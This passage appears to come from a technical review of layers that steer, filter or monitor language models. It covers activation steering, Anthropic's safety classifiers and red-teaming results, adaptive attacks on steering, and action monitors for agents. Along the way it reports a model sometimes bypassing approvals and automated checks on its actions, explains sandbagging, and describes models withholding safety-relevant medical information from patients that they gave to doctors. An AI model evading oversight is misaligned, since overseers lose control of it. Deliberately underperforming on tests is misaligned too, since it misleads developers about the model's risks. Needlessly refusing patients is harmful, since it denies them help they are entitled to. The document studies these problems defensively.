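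Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B to measure how much they vary between prompts. They used a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the strongest directions coincide. For prompts on assorted subjects, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was only around 0.5 even for prompts about a single concept. One linear model per layer is therefore a fair approximation in early and late layers but a rougher one in the middle.

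### Corrections that respond to the prompt

A controller can fit each prompt better by measuring its activation as the model runs. A-LQR, the method of Skifstad and colleagues, does this with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections. At each layer it measures one number, vᵀz, the strength of a feature such as toxicity along a direction v of length one. It compares this with a target β and adds

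u = (β − vᵀz)Kv

where K is a matrix that the engineer computes in advance from the layers' Jacobians, allowing for how a push will spread through later layers. The direction Kv is the same for every prompt, and only the amount changes. Although the underlying model permits a push in any direction, the control channel in use is one line per layer.

The method comes with a bound on the distance δ(k) between the activation and a reference path. Each earlier layer i contributes at most

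‖Φ‖(‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖δ(i)‖²)

The matrix Φ describes how an error at that layer carries forward under control, and L(i) measures the layer's curvature. The term ε(i) arises because the reference path consists of average activations, and a layer applied to one average does not generally produce the next. If the controlled layers shrink errors fast enough, the bound tightens with depth. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from sampled runs, so the error on an unusual prompt could exceed it. The bound also applies to activations, not directly to toxic words.

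They tested A-LQR against earlier methods, including PID Steering and a version of it that they modified to respond to the live activation. The figures are percentages of outputs that a classifier judged toxic:

| Model | Unsteered | PID Steering | PID with live feedback | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

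On the first two models, adding live feedback to PID Steering made almost no difference. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the original version didn't help but the version with feedback did, as would be expected if averages fitted that model's prompts badly. The version with feedback also uses a different target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Plain activation addition brought Qwen-2.5-14B down to 0.16%, but it also damaged the model's other abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 79.4 to 61.2. A-LQR kept that score at 78.5, but on Gemma-2-2B it raised the perplexity of the generated text from 8.95 to 12.26.

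Adding more directions doesn't always add more control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven vectors from different kinds of refusal, many of them far from parallel. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as if there were roughly one control dimension.

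BarrierSteer lets the direction vary as well. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train small neural networks to compute a score b(h) from the hidden state h, which is the activation at one chosen layer. The score is meant to be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Time here runs from token to token. When the score signals a violation, the method makes the smallest change to the model's own step u that satisfies

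∇b(h)ᵀu + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and α sets the strength. For an unsafe state, the condition forces the score to rise. Because the boundary is curved, the direction of the correction varies by state. The method assumes full control over the step, so every disturbance to the hidden state is matched by construction.

On Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues trained barriers for 14 categories of harm. The share of harmful outputs fell from 22.77% to an average of 4.74% with a single barrier and to 0.86% with all 14 combined. Replacing the curved boundaries with flat ones raised the combined figure to 2.89%. In a separate test, they kept the learned barrier as the trigger but used a fixed-direction correction, which worked much less well. The trigger was the same, so the difference lies in the correction.

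Strengthening the correction on the same model by raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 60% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 50.2. Even at the weaker setting, the model scored 13.0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 24.9 for the original model. Simple fixed-direction steering caused a similar drop.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local approximation of how hidden states change, BarrierSteer keeps states that score as safe on the safe side of a learned boundary and steadily moves the others towards it. This keeps the text safe only if the boundary is in the right place. The training labels are coarse because they mark every token in a harmful reply as unsafe, including harmless opening words. On Gemma-2-9B, standard attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against the original model and never against the steered one. Attacks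 that adapt to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time on average, down from 70%, with wide variation between runs. If an attack finds a harmful reply whose hidden states score as safe, BarrierSteer makes no correction, even though it is able to make a suitable one.

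## Filters and refusals on text

A filter on a chat model's text offers much cruder control than a steering vector. It can withhold or replace a reply, but it can't adjust the computation that produced it. In principle, a filter can still prevent the harm from dangerous content without correcting anything inside the model, because instructions for making a weapon, for example, do no harm until someone receives them.

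### From request to reply

Anthropic guards its Claude models with safety classifiers, smaller AI models that score text for particular dangers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the basic design. The name comes from the "constitution", a written set of rules for which content to allow or block. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples based on these rules.

In the original design, an input classifier scores each request and can block it before it reaches the model, but the score can't take the model's reply into account. If the request passes, the model drafts an answer, or it may decline because of its training. An output classifier checks the draft as it streams to the user. It can stop the stream at any moment, but it can't retract words the user has already read.

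Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, merged the two into an "exchange classifier", which scores the request first and then the growing reply together with the request. Their production version begins with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's own activations:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ joins the activations from all layers at the current token, W and b are learned parameters, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. Unlike activation steering, the probe monitors the activations without changing them. A running average over recent tokens keeps one odd word from triggering it.

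When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a raw score before σ converts it. In a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached the second classifier. An alarm from the probe leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can set the probe to raise many alarms without annoying users. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage detects sensitive topics such as biology, while theirs detects attempts to get round the safeguards.

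The system then releases the reply, stops it or hands the request to another model. When the system blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Unlike a plain block, this handover, which Anthropic calls a fallback, lets the layer supply text as well as remove it.

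*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another check, in which Claude briefly assesses each conversation after replying, giving the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which may itself be wrong. The check can't change the reply it assesses, but it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

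### Why dangerous content is a matched failure

A filter either delivers or withholds the reply the model has drafted. If the harm depends only on what the user receives, and receiving nothing is harmless, then withholding the reply cancels the harm, whatever the reply says. This works whether the text resulted from a malicious prompt, a gap in the model's training or chance, because each has its effect through the reply.

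This is still an analogy with the matching condition, and it depends on the two assumptions about harm, but it is the closest a text filter comes to full cancellation. Withholding the reply does not fix a false statement or a missing answer, because the user still needs the right text.

The filter leaves the source of the harm in place, so it must act every time the model writes harmful text. It also applies to the whole reply, so it discards any useful content along with the dangerous part.

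When a service streams a reply, the user keeps whatever arrived before the classifier acted. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on recorded attacks and counted an attack as defeated if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the reply, which they note may understate how many attacks succeed. The error is probably small for a long technical procedure, which is of little use without its later steps, but larger for a dangerous fact that fits in one line. A service could remove this problem by holding the reply until the check is complete, but users would wait longer.

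The argument also assumes that a single reply can cause the harm. When someone combines many harmless replies to cause harm, no decision about one reply can cancel it, so developers need checks across requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one such system for Anthropic's business customers.

The other condition is that every route to the model passes through the layer. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic found that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months on one route, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference to those exchanges, and the remedy was to connect the layer to that route.

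People can also get around a filter through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This can transfer much of the existing model's ability to the copy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* warns that others can release such a copy without adequate safeguards. The filter around the original model does not affect what the copy writes.

Blocking a reply prevents little harm if the user can get the same dangerous information from another model or a public document. Anthropic applies this reasoning to software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In its account of the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and considered searches for easier ones much less risky.

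### Refusal rates and computing cost

The 2025 paper measured false refusals by running the classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, including a later build of the original one:

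| System | Computing cost, with the original design at 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (production version) | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

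The cost column covers only the safeguards, not the model they protect. If the original design added about 23.7% to the model's running cost, the production version would add a little under 1%. Running two classifiers in sequence, together with newer models and other efficiency improvements, cut the cost from 150 to 27.8. Using a probe as the first stage then cut it by another factor of eight, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

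To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack each system, a practice called red-teaming. They looked for a single strategy that drew out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the original design in 695,000 attempts. In the production version, they found one in about 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions.

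One weakness is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. The production version is probably more robust than the original, but the table's ratio of almost four to one is uncertain.

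Paid red-teamers can also miss weaknesses that others find. In the same programme, none of them found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions when the two classifiers were used in sequence. Experts outside the programme did find such strategies, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase per conversation, and a conversation may contain many requests. The 0.05% is a share of requests, measured in December 2025 while the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. It is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table, which is a better comparison. The production version refuses slightly more than the two-classifier system did, but it costs an eighth as much to run.

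At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system refuses one request in 2,000. Most of these refusals are probably mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million requests would contain ten such attempts. The system would refuse 500 of the million, so at least 490 refusals would be mistakes.

Blocking rates come from narrower tests. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers. Cunningham and colleagues had set the probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier lowered the success rate further. The researchers used the same test data to choose how to weight the two scores, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, although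 equal weights did nearly as well. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the new defence.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 blocks one known method of bypassing the safeguards over 99% of the time. That method had prompted US export controls on the model. The figure doesn't measure how often the classifier stops other attacks.

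### False refusals and the safety margin

Any given classifier can miss fewer dangerous requests only if its threshold is set to refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic sets the threshold to block some requests that are very likely harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes this margin as deliberately wide and the safeguards as more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Over-blocking denies help to people with good reasons to ask, including medical researchers and the defenders of computer networks.

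Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The Fable 5 classifiers are meant to block the first two, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that helps both attackers and defenders, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The third group is low-risk work that could also help either side. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin. The fourth group is harmless work, such as debugging, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

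The text of a request often isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its own systems, makes much the same requests as a criminal, and the difference is who is asking and with whose permission. Biology has similar cases. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter could prevent harm in these cases by withholding the reply, but its classifier lacks the information to decide when to do so.

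Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier, without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

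Fable 5.2 reduced blocking again. Pogorelec reports that in early tests across three Anthropic products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Because these figures are relative, they don't show what share of requests Fable 5.2 blocks or how many blocks are mistakes, and they can't be compared with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier model.

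Making a safeguard visible to users can also increase its false positives. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, which let it aim them more narrowly, but it later apologised and made them visible. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

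### One model behind two layers

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations in those fields must apply to use it. Because the weights are identical, any systematic difference in what users receive comes from the intervention layer.

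Anthropic paired the previous versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%. When the safeguards intervened, an older model completed the task, which for cybersecurity was Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes this probably lowered Fable's score. The gap of about five points is therefore a rough measure of how much the layer lowered the score on this test, though chance differences between runs may account for some of it.

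The fallback model also determines how much danger remains after a successful block. Anthropic (2026) reports in a system card that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed much like Opus 4.8, the fallback, on cybersecurity tests. An attacker whose request triggers the classifier still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. If Anthropic switched to a more capable fallback, the remaining danger could grow even if the classifier caught just as much.

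The layer leaves the model's abilities intact. In a test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 has the same ability because it shares the same weights, and the safeguards determine which requests can use it. Anthropic can also narrow the permitted uses without relying on a text classifier alone. Its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, even if they haven't qualified for general access to Mythos.

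Filters also leave the model's behavioural tendencies unchanged. Before releasing the 5.1 versions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals and automated checks on its actions, although it behaved better than Mythos 5 on most measures. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, and classifiers for biology and cybersecurity text do not remove the tendency. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore treats the two 5.2 versions as one model except where the safeguards make an important difference.

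### From refusals to safe completions

A model's own refusals come from training, so Fable and Mythos share them too. This training usually teaches the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. This is much like a filter's choice between delivering and withholding, and requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose are difficult for both.

OpenAI moved away from this approach when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its replacement, safe completions, is based on the safety of the model's reply instead of the apparent intention behind the request. During training, the model is rewarded for being helpful as long as its reply stays within the safety rules, and penalized more for serious violations than for slight ones. If a user asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework, for example, a model trained this way can explain the general safety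 principles, leave out the figures and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI reported that the change made its models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe.

Safe completions replace the two values of g with a choice among all the replies the model could write. The best of these may keep nearly all the useful content and omit all the dangerous detail, which neither value of g could achieve. However, the mechanism is in the weights and depends on the model's judgement of what is dangerous. An external filter can still stop a reply that the model has misjudged.

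## Failures in which the right output is missing

When a reply fails because it lacks something, such as a true answer, a warning or a timely action, withholding the reply leaves the user with even less. A layer that can only remove text cannot supply the missing part.

### False answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A filter withholds 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 of the right ones. The user receives 80 answers, 5 of them wrong, so the error rate among the answers given falls from 20% to 6.25%. But the number of right answers also falls, from 80 to 75. Even a perfect filter, which withheld only the 20 wrong answers, would leave the user with 80 right answers, because a filter cannot correct the wrong ones.

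Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer counts as 1 point, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −L, the unfiltered model scores 80 − 20L and the filtered one 75 − 5L, so the filtered model does better when L is greater than 1/3. L may be close to zero for a pub quiz, but it is far higher for the dose of a drug.

Most tests of language models set L to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who choose models by these scores end up favouring hallucinations (confident falsehoods). OpenAI's blog post on the same research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models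 on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks first by accuracy, with 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering improves the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

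Scoring explains why a model answers when it lacks a fact, but the fact is missing because of the training data. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that after the first stage of training, which only teaches a model to imitate text, its rate of false answers about such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new. Later training can prevent these false answers by teaching the model to decline, but declining, like filtering, can't supply the missing birthday.

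*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, measured the trade-off on four leading models of the time. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the user got the first answer, and otherwise the user got no answer. This is a filter in which the model acts as its own monitor. The shares of wrong answers below are differences between two published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

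| Model | Right, unfiltered | Right, filtered | Wrong, unfiltered | Wrong, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

As in the worked example, every model lost some right answers along with many more wrong ones. The researchers also tried a version in which the model had to answer and picked the better of its two drafts. Right answers rose by one or two points on all four models, compared with a single draft under the same instructions. The ceiling doesn't apply here because the layer can replace one draft with another, but it can still deliver a right answer only if one of the two drafts contains it.

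More recent models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, reports a net score, which rewards right answers and subtracts wrong ones, and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. In the worked example, the filter lowers the hallucination rate from 100% (20 of 20) to 20% (5 of 25), a much larger drop than it produces in the error rate.

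Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if wrong answers do little harm (L below roughly one half), and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if L is higher.

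A model that declines more often can know as much as one that declines less. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions of 30%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Some of this caution may be indiscriminate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, and those that declined most often also tended to decline more often on real things. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up term meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. An intervention layer that first asked whether the thing exists could therefore bring out some knowledge that the original question did not.

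### Missing warnings and referrals

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public on how soon to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels.

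ChatGPT Health gave 64 responses to the four cases that were clear emergencies. In 33 of these responses (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, it missed none. A filter could do little about the 33 bad responses, because withholding one would also withhold the advice to see a doctor within two days, and the patient might then see nobody.

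The 52% is a poor guide to how often real users would get dangerous advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the basic versions of the same four emergencies. It did not test ChatGPT Health, which had missed one of these four according to the original data. With the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer, 17% of the models' answers were not urgent enough. When the messages were written in a patient's own style but the models still had to answer with a letter, the figure was 21%. When the models could answer the same messages in free text, it was 50%, but all of the answers marked as not urgent enough advised care the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours".

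Other tests also found missed emergencies, though fewer. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, a symptom assistant underrated 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), above the study's limit of 5%.

ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard that adds a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a patient who reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. The system can show the banner, so the fault is in whatever triggers it.

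Such an addition is hard to trigger because a missing referral leaves nothing in the text to flag. The model's stated confidence doesn't help much either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each decision. They gave high ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed, so a layer that intervened when confidence was low would have caught none of them.

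Omissions are also the main problem in advice to doctors. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 cases and 1,000 variants from questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and had experts rate 4,249 possible actions. Across 20 language models and 4 clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The true share of omissions may be somewhat lower, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Even so, a filter that removed every bad recommendation would leave most of these errors in place.

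### Ability that a model holds back

A model may be able to produce the right output and still not produce it. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. For example, a model might answer badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, and its developers might then release it with weaker safeguards. The harm comes from the developers' decision, and blocking the bad answers would not correct that decision.

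A filter cannot distinguish sandbagging from ignorance, because in both cases it has only a poor answer to pass on or withhold. A sandbagging model still has the ability in its weights, so a different prompt or a correction to the activations may bring it out, but neither would produce someone's birthday if the model never learned it.

Safety training can produce a similar pattern without any intent to deceive. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses pairs of medical questions in which either a patient or a doctor describes much the same problem. In one pair, the patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give one in all five graded replies, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the case, it gave a schedule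 in all five, so the model had the information and changing the input was enough to elicit it.

Gringras scored the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. Across 22 pairs and five models, the score averaged 0.38 points higher for patients when Claude Opus graded the answers and 0.22 points higher when Gemini 3 Flash did. Which models withheld most also depended on the grader. The gap for Claude Opus's answers was 0.65 points under its own grading but 0.06 under Gemini's, where most of the effect came from Llama 4. The wording and some clinical details also differed within each pair, so the gap doesn't come only from who was asking. Gringras chose scenarios that create tension between caution and helpfulness, so the figures don't apply to ordinary medical questions.

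Models were scored against a checklist of needed actions. When a doctor asked, they covered 82.0% of the actions that safety training tends to discourage, compared with 68.9% when a patient asked. Coverage of the other actions was nearly equal, at 72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients.

Graders can easily overlook omissions. Of 551 responses in which Claude Opus found a harmful omission, Gemini scored 477 (87%) as having none. Two physicians who used Gemini's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rules more than the grader. A more capable monitor would also overlook omissions if its instructions did not specify what a complete answer must contain.

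### When doing nothing causes the harm

Blocking a reply can harm patients. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who never recommends any action, and found that it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems they tested. A filter that withheld every reply would therefore leave patients worse off than any of those systems would, unless someone else stepped in.

The same problem is more immediate for an agent that controls a machine. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, blocking its next command does not stop the car. A layer that can only block commands cannot prevent such a crash, although a layer that can steer may be able to.

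Pandya and colleagues compared the two in a driving simulator. For the layer that only blocks, they retrained LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to recognise dangerous driving, and ended the run whenever it raised an alarm. This gave the lowest crash rate of any guard they tried, because a run that has ended can't crash. But the cars reached their goal no more often than with no guard. Ending the run isn't possible on a real road, so some other action has to take its place.

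### Substituting a safe action

The guard that Pandya and colleagues propose, ReGuard, relies on the safe set, their name for the situations from which some course of action still avoids failure. To find this set, they define a margin ℓ, which measures the distance to failure and is negative once failure has happened. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s(t)) ]

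s(t) is the state of the world at time t, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy has a smallest margin that it ever leads to, and V(z) is the largest of these across all policies. If V(z) is zero or more, z is in the safe set.

The monitor scores each proposed action a with Q(z, a), which is the same quantity assuming the agent takes a next and then acts as safely as possible. If the score is positive, the fallback policy could still recover after the proposed action, so the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

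The second of the three test domains, a simulated shop, illustrates this. The agent must get a shopping cart under a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. A cart is therefore in the safe set if it would fit the budget without its five most expensive items. Seven items at $20 each qualify, because five removals leave $40. Eight such items are outside the safe set from the start, because five removals leave $60. If the agent wastes one turn with the seven-item cart, it can remove only four items, which leaves $60, and it can no longer meet the budget. The wasted turn doesn't change the cart, so a monitor that checks only the total would miss it.

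Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard from a small Llama model with one billion parameters. It learned by trial and error in simulators that showed the results of its actions. In the driving domain, it steered based on a text description of the road. In the third domain, it gave spoken-style advice to a driver, played by another language model, who could ignore the advice.

| Domain | Comparison | Success in comparison | Success with ReGuard |
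|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, steers | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Shopping | The same Llama model, untrained for the task | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Advising an ordinary driver | The driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent advice | The driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

The driving result is the strongest. Using text alone, ReGuard came fairly close to the 85.2% success rate of a controller that could see the true state of the simulated world. However, ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover.

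The shopping test used only eight carts, so the improvement was just two more carts within budget, and GPT-4o did just as well without special training. In the advice tests, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, computed from the true state, so those results measure how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the right action.

### What substitution requires

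A layer that replaces outputs needs a source of correct ones. ReGuard's source is a simulator that reliably signals failure, but Pandya and colleagues note that many domains have no such simulator. For factual questions, the source could be a database or a search engine.

In medicine, a second model can fill this role. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise each other's recommendations, which reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company, probably because models from different companies made different mistakes.

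The easiest way for a layer to supply the missing output is to add a fixed sentence, such as a line about emergency care in every medical reply. But patients would soon learn to ignore that line, or would crowd emergency departments. ChatGPT Health already recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about minor complaints.

The substitute must also take effect, and it may not if a person makes the final decision. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases to manage with or without AI assistance. Those with access to GPT-5.4 produced better plans than those without AI, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had adopted all of these recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's.

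Finally, the layer has to step in while the system can still be kept safe. Formal theory addresses which rules a monitor can enforce by blocking or inserting actions, but no inserted action helps once the system has left the safe set. Pandya and colleagues showed this by pairing LlamaGuard's alarm with a recovery policy trained on the choices of the controller that saw the true state. The policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but letting it take over only at LlamaGuard's alarm barely improved success, because the alarm, with its one-step lookahead, often came too late for the car to avoid a crash.

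## Which rules a monitor of actions can enforce in principle

An AI agent acts in separate steps, such as opening a file or sending a message. A theory of sequences describes a monitor that intercepts these steps, just as equations described the cart and its motor, and it includes an exact counterpart of the matching condition. Its theorems are about lists of actions, so they apply to an AI agent only to the extent that the list covers everything the agent can do.

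Four rules for an office agent illustrate the limits of what a monitor of actions can enforce. The agent reads files, some of them secret, and writes to customers and colleagues.

- The no-sending rule: after reading a secret file, the agent sends nothing more.
- The answering rule: every customer who asks a question eventually gets an answer.
- The deadline rule: every customer gets an answer within three hours.
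- The secrecy rule: nothing the agent sends depends on what the secret files contain.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has only the record of the run so far, with no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if whether a run complies depends on that run alone, no later steps can undo a violation, and every violation is detectable after finitely many steps.

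A rule that meets these requirements is a safety property. Let P be the set of runs that the rule permits, σ any run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that, for some i, no run beginning with σ[..i] is in P

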